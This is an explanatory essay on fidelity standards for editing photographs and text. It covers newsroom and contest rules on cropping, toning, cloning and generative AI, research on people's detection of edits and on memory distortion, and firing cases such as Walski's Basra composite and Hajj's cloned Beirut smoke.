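# Fidelity standards for AI systems that edit, crop or summarise evidence

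## What does it mean for an edited record to be faithful to its source?

A fidelity standard is a rule about how much someone may change a record of an event before other people rely on it. Such rules matter because few people work from the full record. A picture editor crops and brightens a photograph, a transcriber drops the "ums" from an interview, a clerk summarises a long file in a page, and readers then judge what happened from the result. AI tools now do all of these jobs and also draft official documents such as police reports.

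An edited version's source is the recording, photograph or document it was made from, such as the hour of audio behind a one-page extract. For a digital photograph, the capture file is the file as the camera saved it, before any later editing. Fidelity is the degree to which an edited version supports the same conclusions about the event as its source does. Suppose a witness in an audio recording wavers between two dates, and the extract keeps only the moment when she settles on one. Every word in the extract is hers, but it has low fidelity because a reader will think she was surer than she was.

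This definition depends on the conclusions people draw from a record, so the amount of altered material is a poor guide to faithfulness. Brightening a photograph changes nearly every pixel but may not affect what a viewer concludes from it. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a statement's meaning, though it removes only three letters.

### Fidelity and truth

An edited record is faithful if it accurately conveys the content of its source, whether or not that content is true. Suppose a police report puts a car's speed at 40 miles an hour when the car was doing 60. A summary that gives the speed as 40 is faithful but false. If the summariser knows the true speed and silently writes 60, the summary is unfaithful because it no longer matches the report, even though the figure is correct. The correction helps a reader who only wants the speed, but it removes evidence that a lawyer could use to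 judge how careful the officer was. Keeping the 40 and adding a note with the correct speed serves both readers.

A photograph can also be faithful to its source and still mislead. Campbell (2014), in *The Integrity of the Image*, a study of editing practice for the photojournalism foundation World Press Photo, traces staged pictures back to the 1850s and counts Roger Fenton's "The Valley of the Shadow of Death" (1855) among them. Even a perfect print of a staged picture shows a staged scene. Campbell also describes propagandists who recirculated Ron Haviv's photographs of the 1992 Bosnian War as scenes from the conflict in Ukraine. Comparing those pictures with Haviv's originals would not have exposed the lie, which was about where and when he took them. A fidelity check catches damage done after the recording, but checking what happened before it, or what the caption claims, takes ordinary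 reporting.

### Four things an edit can do

An editor can add something, remove something, replace one thing with another, or change the emphasis. For a study of doctored photos, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017, *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*) inserted a boat into a river scene and deleted links between the tower columns of a suspension bridge. Deng (2026, *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*) had an AI model turn a dog into a cat. *Time* changed the emphasis of O.J. Simpson's police mug shot by darkening it for a 1994 cover.

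The same four operations work on a sentence. Take "The driver braked hard, but the car hit the cyclist" as the source:

| Edit | Result | What a reader now thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Add | The driver braked hard, but the speeding car hit the cyclist. | The driver was breaking the law. |
| Remove | The car hit the cyclist. | Perhaps nobody tried to stop. |
| Replace | The driver braked late, but the car hit the cyclist. | The driver was careless. |
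| Change emphasis | The car hit the cyclist, but the driver braked hard. | The driver did what he could. |

The last version has exactly the words of the source in a different order.

A content change is an edit that adds, removes, moves or replaces something the source recorded, like the boat or the missing bridge links. Toning means adjusting brightness, contrast or colour without adding or removing objects, as when an editor lightens an underexposed face. A material change is any change that could alter what a reasonable reader or viewer concludes, so both content changes and toning can be material. The boat is a content change, but it wouldn't matter to most viewers unless the question is whether boats can use the river. Darkening the mug shot is toning, but it could well affect how menacing the suspect looks. Newsroom codes mostly go by the kind of edit and forbid content changes outright,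 so editors don't have to argue about the effects of each one.

Toning an image can change its content. Campbell mentions a Swiss tabloid that in 1997 recoloured a pool of water at the site of the Luxor massacre to look like a stream of blood. The tabloid did not move or paste in any object, but viewers saw blood that had not been there. Darkening a shadow enough can also hide whatever was in it.

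Removal also differs between pictures and text. *Human Detection of Machine-Manipulated Media* describes an AI system that finds an object, deletes it and fills the gap with an approximation of the background. Because something has to fill the gap, taking a person out of a photograph always means inventing a piece of wall or grass, whereas words can be cut from a sentence without putting anything in their place.

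A clean verbatim transcript leaves out fillers, false starts and repetitions but keeps every other word, so "I, um, I never saw the knife" becomes "I never saw the knife". An unsupported claim is a statement in a summary or transcript that the source does not support, like "speeding" in the table. A material omission is something left out whose absence changes what a reader would conclude, like the braking. Researchers who work on language models, the AI systems that generate text, call an output faithful if the source supports everything in it. This is narrower than fidelity. "The car hit the cyclist" is faithful in this sense, but a reader who saw only that sentence would misjudge the driver, so methods for scoring summaries have to account for material omissions too.

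### Why an untouched photograph is already processed

A digital camera does not record a finished picture, so fidelity in photography cannot simply mean leaving the camera's picture alone.

A camera's sensor is a grid of light-sensitive elements, each of which builds up an electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it. The charge doesn't depend on colour, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, and each element measures one colour. A colour picture needs all three values at every point, so software calculates the two missing ones from neighbouring elements, a step called demosaicing. In Campbell's worked example, four neighbouring elements measure 38, 42, 44 and 36, and the software fills in their average, 40. Software computes two-thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph this way, so a 12-megapixel camera measures 12 million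 values and computes 24 million.

Software then corrects for the tint of the light, sets the contrast and suppresses noise. A raw file keeps the sensor's own readings, one number per pixel, so the photographer can make these choices later on a computer. If the photographer saves a compressed JPEG instead, the camera applies its manufacturer's settings and typically discards some of the range between the darkest and brightest tones. Manufacturers use different settings, so two cameras pointed at the same street can save visibly different pictures before anyone edits them.

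The capture file can serve as a baseline for judging edits, even though Campbell is correct that digital photography has no original image. The sensor's readings do not change after the shutter closes, and they limit what an honest conversion into a picture can look like. World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters* describes a forensic comparison of contest entries with the original camera files, which depends on such a baseline.

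Demosaicing also differs from generative enhancement, in which a model sharpens, enlarges or repairs an image by filling in detail the camera did not record. Demosaicing estimates a colour from measurements right beside it, and averaging four neighbours cannot add an object such as a boat to the scene. When a generative model turns a blurred number plate into crisp digits, and the blur has wiped out the originals, the new digits can only come from what the model learned from other plates in its training data. Phones make the baseline less certain. Google's "Best Take" feature merges the best parts of several shots, so the saved picture may show a moment not quite as it occurred.

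### How well people spot edits

Readers could avoid depending on the editor by looking at the source, but they seldom have it. Most do not check even when they could, according to research cited in *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024). The next best thing is an edit history, a record, kept with the file, of the tools used and the changes made, such as "cropped, brightened, background filled by AI". Content Credentials, also known as C2PA, is an open technical standard for attaching a signed edit history to a media file, so that a viewer could see, for instance, that an agency cropped a picture after the camera saved it.

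People often fail to spot altered photographs. In the first of two online experiments, Nightingale and colleagues showed 707 people ten photographs each, half of them altered. The alterations were airbrushed faces, added or removed objects, distorted geometry, impossible shadows, or all of these at once. Participants classified 66% of the photographs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 72% of the originals and 60% of the altered pictures, and they located 45% of the alterations on a grid laid over the image, against 24% by chance. The second experiment used 659 people and new photographs that the researchers took themselves so they could be sure the originals were unaltered. Participants classified 62% of these correctly and located 56% of the alterations.

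These people knew that they were looking for fakes and had as long as they liked. The typical participant in the first experiment spent about 30 seconds on each picture, far longer than most newspaper readers would, so casual viewers probably do worse with edits of similar quality. In the second experiment, the amount an edit changed the pixels strongly predicted whether people caught it (a correlation of 0.80), so a small edit may go unnoticed even when it changes an important detail. Looking for physical mistakes is also unreliable. In *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) ran seven experiments on shadows and reflections and found detection poor throughout, though better for larger errors.

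Newer studies with AI edits give similar or lower figures. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) tested 153 people, who correctly judged 71.6% of real photographs and 63.8% of AI-edited ones. The AI tools had subtly re-rendered the whole image, not just the edited patch. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the patch, which common editing software can do, accuracy on edited images fell to 56.2%. People still did better than guessing, since they wrongly flagged only about 28% of the real photographs.

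Deng's experiment helps to explain the misses. Fifty-nine people judged 60 images while a webcam tracked their gaze. When a picture had been edited, they looked at the altered region in about four-fifths of trials but gave the right answer in only about half (841 of 1,704). Large edits drew more of their gaze, but whether they recognised an edit as fake depended mainly on whether it made sense in the scene. They were more likely to miss a cat in place of a dog than a toaster in place of a dog. Webcam tracking is coarse and the sample is small, so the exact gap between looking and recognising is uncertain. The finding is still relevant because the edits an editor would be tempted to make are nearly always plausible.

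The best image-editing tools may already produce edits that casual viewers can detect no better than chance. In the user study for an editing method called *CannyEdit* (2025), 96 general users and 41 people with experience of AI images saw an edited picture beside a real one and tried to identify the edited one. The general users were right 49.2% of the time and the experienced group 42%. Participants identified rival tools' edits 76% to 89% of the time. CannyEdit's developers ran this test themselves and used only edits that had come out well, so it shows their tool at its best. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, trained researchers could not reliably distinguish authentic laboratory images from AI-manipulated ones.

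### How edits change memory

An edited record can also mislead people who saw the event for themselves. In the classic demonstration, from 2002, researchers showed 20 people a doctored childhood photograph of themselves in a hot-air balloon and led them through guided imagery exercises. Half came to remember some of a ride that never took place. Fstoppers' *How a Doctored Photo Created False Memories* (2026) points out that the photograph alone accounted for less than a third of the false memories, so much of the effect came from the guided imagery.

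Pataranutaporn and colleagues, a team led from the MIT Media Lab, ran a study without the coaching. They showed 200 Americans 24 photographs and then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. Depending on their group, participants next saw the same photographs, the same set with 12 photographs edited by AI, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. The edits included adding a military vehicle, removing signs of melting ice and changing a woman's expression. Participants then answered questions about the original photographs.

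| Second set | False memories |
|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 18.9% |
| Videos of unedited photographs | 23.7% |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% |
| Videos of AI-edited photographs | 38.7% |

People in the last group were also more confident in their false memories than people who had seen only unedited pictures. Some error is normal, as the first row shows. The test came minutes after the pictures, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Every group, even the one with unedited photographs, saw the label "AI-enhanced image". The edits therefore distorted memory despite the label, but the study can't show whether the label reduced the distortion.

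Misleading text can also distort memory. In a 2025 experiment summarised by the MIT Media Lab, 180 people read an article, and some then read a misleading summary of it or discussed it with a misleading chatbot. The summary increased false memories, and the chatbot increased them more. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports a test by Georgetown University and the University of Washington in which 331 people watched an animated video of a car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian, then read a written summary one or two days later. Those given an accurate summary recalled key details correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those given an inaccurate one. Whether the researchers attributed the summary to an AI or to a human made no difference, but a specific warning that a summary contains errors might have more effect.

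*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 432 people that used an AI-generated police report of a domestic-violence incident. Errors in the report distorted what people remembered. Two safeguards, one of which had people actively review the report, gave only partial protection.

All of these participants had some earlier knowledge of the event or article to compare with the flawed version, but someone who first learns of an event from an edited photograph has none. When courts need someone to vouch for a picture, they often ask a witness. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, as Nightingale and colleagues describe them, a witness can authenticate a photograph by confirming that it is fair and accurate, and the photographer need not testify. A witness who has already absorbed an edit into memory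 could confirm the altered picture in good faith.

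## Which edits do newsroom codes allow, and why?

Most of the written rules on editing news photographs date from about 1990, when newspapers and agencies were replacing darkrooms with computers and a picture editor could remove a lamppost from a street scene in minutes. That year the Associated Press (AP), an agency that supplies pictures to newsrooms worldwide, issued a memo on editing, which Nieman Reports has published. AP promised never to change the content of a photograph. It still allowed the usual darkroom adjustments: cropping, black-and-white toning, burning (darkening part of a print by giving it extra light) and dodging (lightening part of it by holding light back).

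The US National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) approved its own statement in November 1990, revised it in July 1991 and added it to its bylaws in June 1995, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*. The text appears in *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation* from RTDNA, an association of broadcast journalists, and contains two tests, one stricter than the other. The first makes it wrong to alter a photograph's content in a way that deceives the public. The second makes it a breach of ethics to alter the editorial content "in any degree". If a photographer edited a drinks can out of a photograph of a mayor's speech, the first test might allow it, because hardly anyone would call the result deceptive, but the second would not.

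General statements of principle still tend to object to edits that deceive, but working rules are mostly stricter. *National Press Photographers Association Best of Photojournalism 2026*, which sets out the rules of the NPPA's annual contest, bars photographers from adding, moving or removing any object or person, whether or not the change would mislead anyone.

One reason for such strictness, given in the 1990 statement, is that photojournalists preserve pictures as a historical record. Editors cannot know what a historian will want from a picture in fifty years, and the drinks can might help to date the speech. The NPPA also pointed out that the new tools made changes "virtually undetectable", so readers could not check whether a deletion was as harmless as the editor thought. Campbell also worries that a few doctored pictures can undermine trust in all the others. The drawback of the strict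 rule is that it catches trivial edits too, and photographers have lost their jobs over changes that barely affected what a picture meant.

### Allowed, forbidden and left to judgement

Current codes agree on most edits, sometimes down to the wording. The New York Times's guidelines on integrity forbid staff to add, rearrange, reverse, distort or remove people or objects, and World Press Photo's *Judging Procedures 2026 Contest* uses the same five verbs. Reversing means flipping a picture left to right, which would put a wedding ring on the wrong hand. A contest's rules bind only its entrants, but photo agencies often align with World Press Photo's principles, according to The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited*.

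| Edit | Usual status | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Allowed | Only to drop unimportant material at the edges |
| Cleaning off sensor dust or scratches on scanned film | Allowed | The one accepted use of cloning |
| Converting colour to black and white | Allowed | Must not hide anything |
| Adjusting brightness, contrast and colour | Left to judgement | "Minor" changes pass, "excessive" ones fail |
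| Adding, removing, moving or flipping people or objects | Forbidden | No exception for small things |
| Extending a picture beyond its frame | Forbidden | None |
| Staging a news event | Forbidden | Portraits have their own rules |
| Blurring a face | Left to judgement | Where the law or someone's safety requires it |
| Photo-illustration | Allowed | Needs a label, and may not pass as news |

Newsroom codes allow cropping as an exception to their rules against removing content. The exception makes sense if a crop only repeats the choice the photographer made when pointing the camera. Readers know that every photograph has edges, and whatever remains inside them is still where the camera recorded it. Deleting something from the middle of the frame, however, forces the editor to invent what fills the gap. World Press Photo allows cropping only to remove "extraneous details". A distracting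 object near the border must stay if no crop can remove it, and the photographer may not copy parts of the border outwards to make a neater crop possible. NPPA likewise forbids extending the canvas. Deciding what is extraneous takes judgement, and a bad crop can mislead as badly as a deletion.

Cloning means copying pixels from one part of a picture over another. Photographers may clone out dust because it was never part of the scene. The 2008 edition of the Reuters handbook limits the cloning tool to a radius of under 100 pixels and recommends that photographers leave the job to a picture desk with a properly calibrated screen. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* shows how narrow the exception is. Its list of forbidden removals, drawn from entries to past contests, includes shadows, spots of reflected light, small objects and marks on a person's body. Light from the scene made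 those reflected spots, even though they may look like flaws.

Blurring a face can prevent harm but makes an image less accurate, and newsroom codes differ on when to allow it. Campbell found that some organisations permit blurring where the law requires it or where they judge it necessary. Reuters forbids blurring in photographs, but its video staff may pixelate footage for legal reasons and should explain why in the script. World Press Photo requires photographers to hide the identity of any child who is a victim of sexual abuse, yet its ban on altering content has exceptions only for cropping and removing dust. The simplest way to satisfy both rules is to photograph the child from behind or in shadow.

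The codes also cover staging. It happens before the shutter opens, so it is not an edit, but a staged picture misleads in the same way as a doctored one. Reuters photographers may not direct people or move objects on a news assignment, though they may direct a portrait. When people perform for the cameras, the caption must make that plain. One of the handbook's model captions describes the Nobel laureate Wangari Maathai hugging a tree "for photographers". The NPPA's contest rules are more detailed and even forbid giving subjects particular clothes to wear. World Press Photo is a little more lenient and accepts some deliberate re-enactments if they serve the story and the caption discloses them. A capture file cannot reveal staging, so the contest relies on outside researchers to look into the circumstances of the winning pictures.

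A photo-illustration is a picture that someone has altered or arranged to make a point, such as a banker's head on a puppet's body. Most newsrooms accept these if the credit or caption labels them as photo-illustrations. The Times doesn't require the label for portraits or for still lifes such as pictures of food and shoes. Campbell's interviewees treated nature and sports pictures much like news, but described no limits for fashion pictures.

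Reuters accepts composite images, such as those showing the stages of a lunar eclipse, if the caption names the technique, but it bans them from news assignments regardless of the caption. The ban is probably wise, because pictures lose their captions when people share them, and a reader who sees the composite without its caption would think it shows a single moment.

### Where toning becomes manipulation

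World Press Photo's first rule on manipulation, from 2009, allowed only retouching that conformed to "currently accepted standards in the industry". No one had established whether such standards existed, and in 2014 the foundation commissioned Campbell to find out.

Campbell approached 95 directors of photography, senior photo editors, agency staff and experts in digital forensics in the 19 countries that had sent the most entrants to that year's contest. Forty-five people from 15 countries answered, but nobody from Spain, Mexico, Kenya or South Africa did. He also collected written codes, which were rare outside North America. Only two organisations elsewhere sent him one. Codes are common in the United States, where Consumer Reports' *Photo Manipulation Policies* (2013) covers 38 organisations by Campbell's count.

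All respondents said that adding or removing content was unacceptable in news and documentary pictures, and that limited cropping, toning and colour adjustment were acceptable. They also agreed that toning could go too far. They called acceptable changes "minor", "normal", "subtle" or "moderate" and unacceptable ones "excessive", but none could say where the line was. They judged case by case, often by asking how the photographer had seen the scene.

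This is good evidence that the profession shares a norm, but weaker evidence of what its members do in practice. The respondents were senior people describing their own standards to the organisation behind a leading photojournalism contest, so an editor who tolerated cloning would have had little reason to say so. More than half of those approached did not reply.

Several groups have tried to define the missing boundary between acceptable editing and manipulation. The photo lab 10b, which processes pictures for photojournalists, uses the word "manipulation" only when someone has replaced or cloned pixels. That test is easy to apply, but under it the Swiss tabloid's recoloured water at Luxor would not count as manipulation.

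A more useful test is whether the edit removes detail. Under the Reuters handbook, a photographer who darkens a shadow must leave some visible trace of everything that can be seen in the raw file. World Press Photo prohibits changes in contrast, density or colour that significantly alter content by obscuring or eliminating information. Under either rule, if the raw file shows a second man in the doorway and the published picture shows a black rectangle, the toning went too far, even if it looks tasteful.

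World Press Photo bars changes in hue so large that the final colours diverge from the originals. The NPPA gives the example of a grey sky turned blue, although photographers may correct a colour cast caused by the wrong camera setting. This standard is easier to apply to a sky than to a dim room lit by three kinds of bulb, where the original colours are hard to determine.

None of these tests would reliably have caught *Time*'s darkened picture of O.J. Simpson, because the darkening could have kept every feature of his face and much the same hues. The NPPA's wording comes closest, since it also covers toning that significantly alters content by "enhancing or diminishing" something in the frame, but that phrase is so broad that editors would still have to use their judgement.

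Reuters went furthest towards replacing judgement with fixed settings. Its handbook specifies sharpening at 300% with a radius of 0.3 pixels and forbids sharpening only part of a picture. Photographers may stretch the tones until the darkest and brightest parts of the image reach the ends of the scale, but no further. They may not use the automatic version of that adjustment or the saturation control. Some rules still require judgement, such as those permitting "subtle" use of the burn tool and "minor" colour correction.

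### The trouble with "darkroom techniques"

Many codes try to avoid the vagueness by comparing digital edits with darkroom practice. They accept an adjustment if a printer could traditionally have made it. Campbell thinks this is a poor standard for two reasons. First, skilled printers could fake almost anything in a darkroom. They put politicians' heads on other people's bodies and removed rivals who had fallen from favour, and the photojournalist W. Eugene Smith spliced negatives together. Second, the comparison assumes there is an original image to stay close to, like a negative, and digital photography has none.

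Darkrooms were used for fakery, but this is less damaging to the codes than it looks, because they were based on what honest printers did, which excludes the work of Stalin's retouchers. AP's memo referred to the "established norms" of printing and named the methods it meant. NPPA's *Code of Ethics* records that the organisation's older rules condemned altering content "electronically or in the darkroom" alike. The real weakness is that a traditional method can still be taken too far. A printer could burn a background to solid black with a technique on everybody's approved list. Many younger photographers have also never worked in a darkroom and have only a vague idea of what its norms were.

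Campbell's claim that no original image exists matters more for toning than for content. Whether the sensor recorded light from a man in a doorway is a matter of fact. But the raw data can yield many honest pictures of him, some brighter than others, so "closer to the original" can't settle how bright he should look. Campbell concludes that newsrooms should worry less about what an image is and more about its purpose. He also wants photographers to keep the untouched file beside the edited one, with a history of the changes.

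### Checking against the capture file

World Press Photo has required late-round entrants to supply their capture files since 2014, and under the 2026 rules an entrant who cannot supply them is eliminated. Two independent analysts compare each entry with its capture file.

The files required depend on the format. One raw frame is enough. A photographer who shot JPEGs has to send at least seven frames: the entry, the three before it and the three after it. Phone pictures need the same seven frames, and the unedited photograph has to be emailed straight from the phone. Film photographers send unretouched scans and a contact sheet. It makes sense to require more frames for JPEGs because, as Campbell notes, forensic analysts treat a raw file as a reasonable guarantee that the camera made it, whereas anyone can edit a JPEG and save it again. The neighbouring frames make forgery much harder because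 a forger would have to alter all seven consistently.

If the analysts find that someone has added, moved or removed people or objects, the organisers exclude the entry themselves. If the analysts find heavy toning, they present the case to the global jury, which consists of the chairs of the six regional juries and an overall chair, and the jury decides. This procedure makes sense because comparing two files can show whether an object has vanished and how far the tones have moved, but not how much toning is too much. It can still look lopsided, since a photographer who removes one small reflection can't appeal to the jury, while one who darkens half the frame has the case discussed.

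In 2015 Reuters told its freelance photographers to stop sending pictures processed from raw files. They could still shoot raw for themselves, but they had to send JPEGs saved by the camera, with little more than cropping and a correction of levels. The agency cited ethics, because its pictures were supposed to reflect reality and not interpret it artistically, and speed, because photographers who skip the raw conversion can file sooner.

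The rule limits toning, because a photographer can make a raw file much more dramatic than a JPEG before the image visibly degrades. It doesn't prevent changes to content, since cloning a soldier out of a JPEG is as easy as cloning him out of any other file. If the camera renders a dark street badly, the photographer can be left with a JPEG that misrepresents the scene and has too little recorded detail to correct it. The rule also makes the camera manufacturer's interpretation the official original, which is a slightly arbitrary answer to Campbell's question.

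World Press Photo wants the raw file as evidence of what the sensor recorded, whereas Reuters distrusted it as a starting point for editing. These positions don't really conflict, so a newsroom could sensibly follow both, publishing from the JPEG and archiving the raw file in case anyone challenges the picture.

### AI tools

World Press Photo's rules for 2026 sort AI tools and phone settings as follows:

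| Tool or setting | Rule for the 2026 contest |
|---|---|
| Wholly generated images | Automatic disqualification |
| Generative fill, which replaces a selected area with AI-made content | Automatic disqualification |
| AI enlargement, with Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI as the named examples | Breaks the rules immediately |
| Denoising, automatic adjustment of levels, colour or contrast, and AI selection of an object for local adjustment | May be acceptable to a limited extent, which the organisers and global jury determine |
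| Phone pictures in standard mode | Eligible |
| Phone pictures in HDR, portrait or panorama mode, or with creative lighting effects | Not eligible |

The general principle behind the table is that an AI-powered tool is acceptable only if it does not significantly change the image as a whole, add new information or remove information that the camera captured.

Taken literally, the last part would forbid much that the same rules permit. Converting a picture to black and white removes colour information, and cropping removes whatever lay outside the crop. The principle works only if "information" means something like what a viewer can learn about the scene from the picture, and somebody then has to judge what that is. That seems to be why the rules allow only limited denoising. Noise is random speckle, mostly from dim light and the camera's electronics, and removing it loses nothing about the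 scene. But a strong denoiser can also remove fine rain or skin texture as if it were noise.

The rules for enlargement are stricter because a bigger picture needs pixels that the camera never recorded. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixels, so three out of four must be added. World Press Photo objects that these tools rely on generative models, which supply new information to enlarge and sharpen images. The ban applies even if an enlarged face looks exactly like the original, which fits the practice of judging edits by kind.

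The phone rule follows from the requirement that each entry be a single frame from a single exposure. HDR (high dynamic range) merges exposures to show detail in both bright and dark areas, and panorama mode stitches frames together. Portrait mode uses software to blur the background. But many phones now also merge several frames in their standard mode without telling the user, so restricting which mode a photographer picks only partly controls what the phone does.

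In 2023, World Press Photo announced that entrants in its Open Format category, which welcomed mixed media, could use generative AI as long as lens-based photographs remained at the centre of the work. It defined a photograph as something that captures light on a sensor or film, "a record of a physical moment", and held that generative tools therefore cannot make one. It wanted an exception for Open Format because winners there already overlaid graphics and text on their pictures, and limiting the tools for those parts seemed illogical. It dropped the idea after several days of criticism, according to its *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories*. The 2027 contest still bans generative fill and generated images, according to World Press Photo's *Frequently asked questions*.

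The NPPA's 2026 contest rules prohibit using generative AI to "create, add, remove, expand or alter" images or video in any way, on the grounds that the content of a picture is "locked at the moment it is recorded". The ban extends to what lies outside the frame, so a photographer may not generate the rest of a crowd beyond its edge, even to fill out a page layout.

Associated Press (AP) guidance says that because its journalists do not alter any elements of photos, video or audio, they may not use generative AI to add or subtract any. According to Poynter (2023), which reported the guidance when it came out that August, AP also will not transmit AI-generated images from elsewhere that it suspects or knows to be false depictions of reality. It makes an exception when an AI illustration or artwork is itself the subject of a news story, and the caption must then label it clearly. AP later loosened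 its rules for text. Barrett's *Updates to generative AI standards* lists trials for Spanish translations, story summaries and headlines, but not pictures, with a journalist editing each result. AI denoising and sharpening are not generative fill, so they presumably fall under AP's general rule on images. Associated Press' *Telling the Story* says staff may make minor adjustments such as cropping, dodging and burning, but should otherwise leave every element alone.

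Smaller newsrooms often have no such policy. The Poynter Institute, a journalism school, offers them a template. Its 2025 update adds a section on visual AI that puts accuracy above aesthetics and prohibits manipulating images of real people and events. Poynter (2025) lets each newsroom decide whether to use AI for other images or ban it altogether.

Reuters' 2008 handbook predates generative editing, but its ban on "additions or deletions" to the subject matter of a picture plainly covers generative fill. Its lists of specific tools have aged less well. Campbell noticed in 2014 that they already lacked Photoshop's Content-Aware Fill, an early automatic gap-filler. The handbook also advises against third-party noise-reduction plug-ins unless a chief photographer is satisfied that people are using them properly. Such plug-ins mostly smoothed speckle at the time, but a chief photographer approving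 one now would also have to check whether it redraws the detail underneath.

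## How have the rules been enforced, and what did the cases settle?

Newspapers and agencies enforce their photo codes mostly by dismissing people, and contests do so by excluding entries. The photographers have often admitted the edit, so the arguments were about whether it mattered. This makes the cases a good guide to how editors apply the rules.

### Joining two pictures of one scene

On 30 March 2003 Brian Walski of the *Los Angeles Times* photographed a British soldier near Basra directing civilians to take cover from Iraqi fire. No single frame satisfied him, so he joined the left side of one to the right side of another on his laptop and transmitted the result with 12 other pictures. The *Times* and the *Hartford Courant* put it on their front pages. According to *Digital Deception*, Johnston's (2003) account for the *American Journalism Review*, a *Courant* employee noticed that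 several civilians in the background appeared twice, and the paper told the *Times*'s director of photography, Colin Crawford. Crawford reached Walski by satellite phone and fired him after he admitted the edit.

The Los Angeles Times' *Editor's Note* explains that the paper's policy forbids altering the content of news photographs. The *Times* also reprinted the composite with the two frames Walski had used, so readers could see what he had done.

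Everything in the composite had been in front of Walski's camera within a few moments. But a viewer would naturally assume that the soldier's gesture and the crowd's reaction happened at the same instant, and no frame recorded them together. Walski's dismissal settled that a news photograph is evidence of a single moment, and that an editor cannot defend a composite by pointing out that each half is real. "The line is very clear here and I crossed it," Walski told the magazine. He blamed the pressure he had put on himself to produce great pictures.

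### Toning without cloning

Patrick Schneider of *The Charlotte Observer* lost three awards in 2003 and his job in 2006, and the complaint both times was about toning.

The first case began when two photographers complained about Schneider to the North Carolina Press Photographers Association, which took the matter to his newspaper, the *Observer*. Editors there looked through thousands of his images and objected to only a handful. After nearly a month of negotiation, the paper released raw files to the association. The association's board voted 4–0 to take back his awards, with one member, an *Observer* photographer, abstaining. The paper suspended Schneider for three days without pay.

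The dispute was over Schneider's backgrounds. He had used "hand of God" burning, which darkens the surroundings until the subject seems to stand in a beam of light. Chuck Liddy, the association's president, said that this had made parking lots, fences and people disappear. Schneider replied that he was using traditional darkroom tools with more precision, and that the National Press Photographers Association had opinions but no firm standard on how dark a background may be.

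Schneider had a point about the missing standard. In a column for Poynter (2003), Kenneth Irby, who founded the institute's photojournalism programme, admitted that he dodged and burned too, and proposed a limit: a photographer goes too far when he removes or destroys visual content, whatever the tool. By that limit, comparing his edits to darkroom practice did not excuse Schneider. The *Observer*'s editor, Jennie Buckner, concluded that he had not intended to deceive anyone, but the paper still suspended him.

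In September 2003 the *Charlotte Observer* put its policy in writing as eight rules, which Poynter reproduces in *Charlotte Observer Photo Correction/Editing Guidelines* (2003). The rules limit adjustments to standard dodging and burning, forbid "aggressively" toning a background under any circumstance, and require that "no colors will be altered from the original scene photographed."

Schneider broke the colour rule in July 2006 with a picture of a firefighter on a ladder, silhouetted against the early sun. The sky was brownish grey in the original file but deep red in the newspaper, where the sun also had a more distinct halo. Schneider said he had underexposed the picture to offset the glare and was only restoring the colour he had seen, according to Popular Photography's *Newspaper Photog Fired for Altering Photo* (2008). Rick Thames, by then the editor, fired him.

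The written rule protects the colours of the scene, and Schneider claimed that his red was closer to the scene than the file's. He may have been right, since underexposure can dull a sunrise, but Thames went by the file. If photographers could correct the file from memory, nobody else could check a colour change. Thames compared the situation to that of a reporter whose tape recorder fails and who has to report the story again, because journalists may not recreate what they missed. The comparison isn't perfect, since a reporter can still paraphrase a lost interview from memory, and readers can see that a paraphrase isn't a quotation. They can't see whether a colour in a photograph was recorded by the camera or adjusted from memory.

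### What one fake does to the rest of the archive

In August 2006, less than two weeks after Schneider's dismissal, Reuters distributed a picture of Beirut after an Israeli air strike. Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelancer, had used the cloning tool to thicken and spread the smoke. Bloggers spotted the edit because the same curls repeated throughout the plumes. Hajj said he had been trying to remove dust marks, according to Newswatch's *Reuters says freelancer manipulated Lebanon photos* (2006). Codes allow cloning only for removing dust, which would not have made the column of smoke bigger.

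Reuters stopped working with him, then found a second altered picture, in which he had multiplied the flares dropped by an Israeli jet. It withdrew all 920 of his photographs from its archive, though almost none had drawn complaints. The agency sells pictures on the promise that they are unaltered, and it could no longer make that promise about anything he had filed.

The following year Allan Detrich of *The Blade*, in Toledo, Ohio, photographed a college baseball team kneeling at a memorial to teammates who had died in a bus crash. Similar pictures in other newspapers showed a pair of legs beneath a banner in the background, but the legs were missing from Detrich's. He said that he had made that version for himself and sent it by mistake. *The Blade* then reviewed the 947 pictures he had submitted since January and found that he had altered 79 of them. He had erased people, utility poles,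 wires and electrical outlets, and had added objects such as tree branches to some pictures. He resigned in April 2007.

Few of Detrich's edits would have changed what a reader concluded about the news. Together they are still alarming, because for months he had been deciding alone which parts of Ohio readers should see, and his editors had not noticed. The case also made it normal to search a photographer's back catalogue after the first discovery. The *Sacramento Bee* did this in 2012 after a reader queried Bryan Patrick's picture of two egrets and a frog, which turned out to be a composite of two frames. Poynter (2012) reports that the paper suspended Patrick, found two more altered pictures going back to 2009, and then fired him. In one, he had removed a shadow from a field of sunflowers.

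### Small deletions

Stepan Rudik, a Ukrainian photographer, won third prize for sports stories in the 2010 World Press Photo contest with a series on street fighting in Kyiv. The organisers compared his entry with the raw files and took back the prize because he had removed a small piece of someone's foot from the background of one picture, which showed a hand being bandaged.

Rudik also cropped away most of the frame, converted the picture to black and white, darkened the edges and added grain. These edits changed its look much more than removing the foot did, but they were not why he lost the prize. He argued, correctly, that the foot was not part of his subject. The organisers judged the kind of edit, regardless of the size or importance of what he removed.

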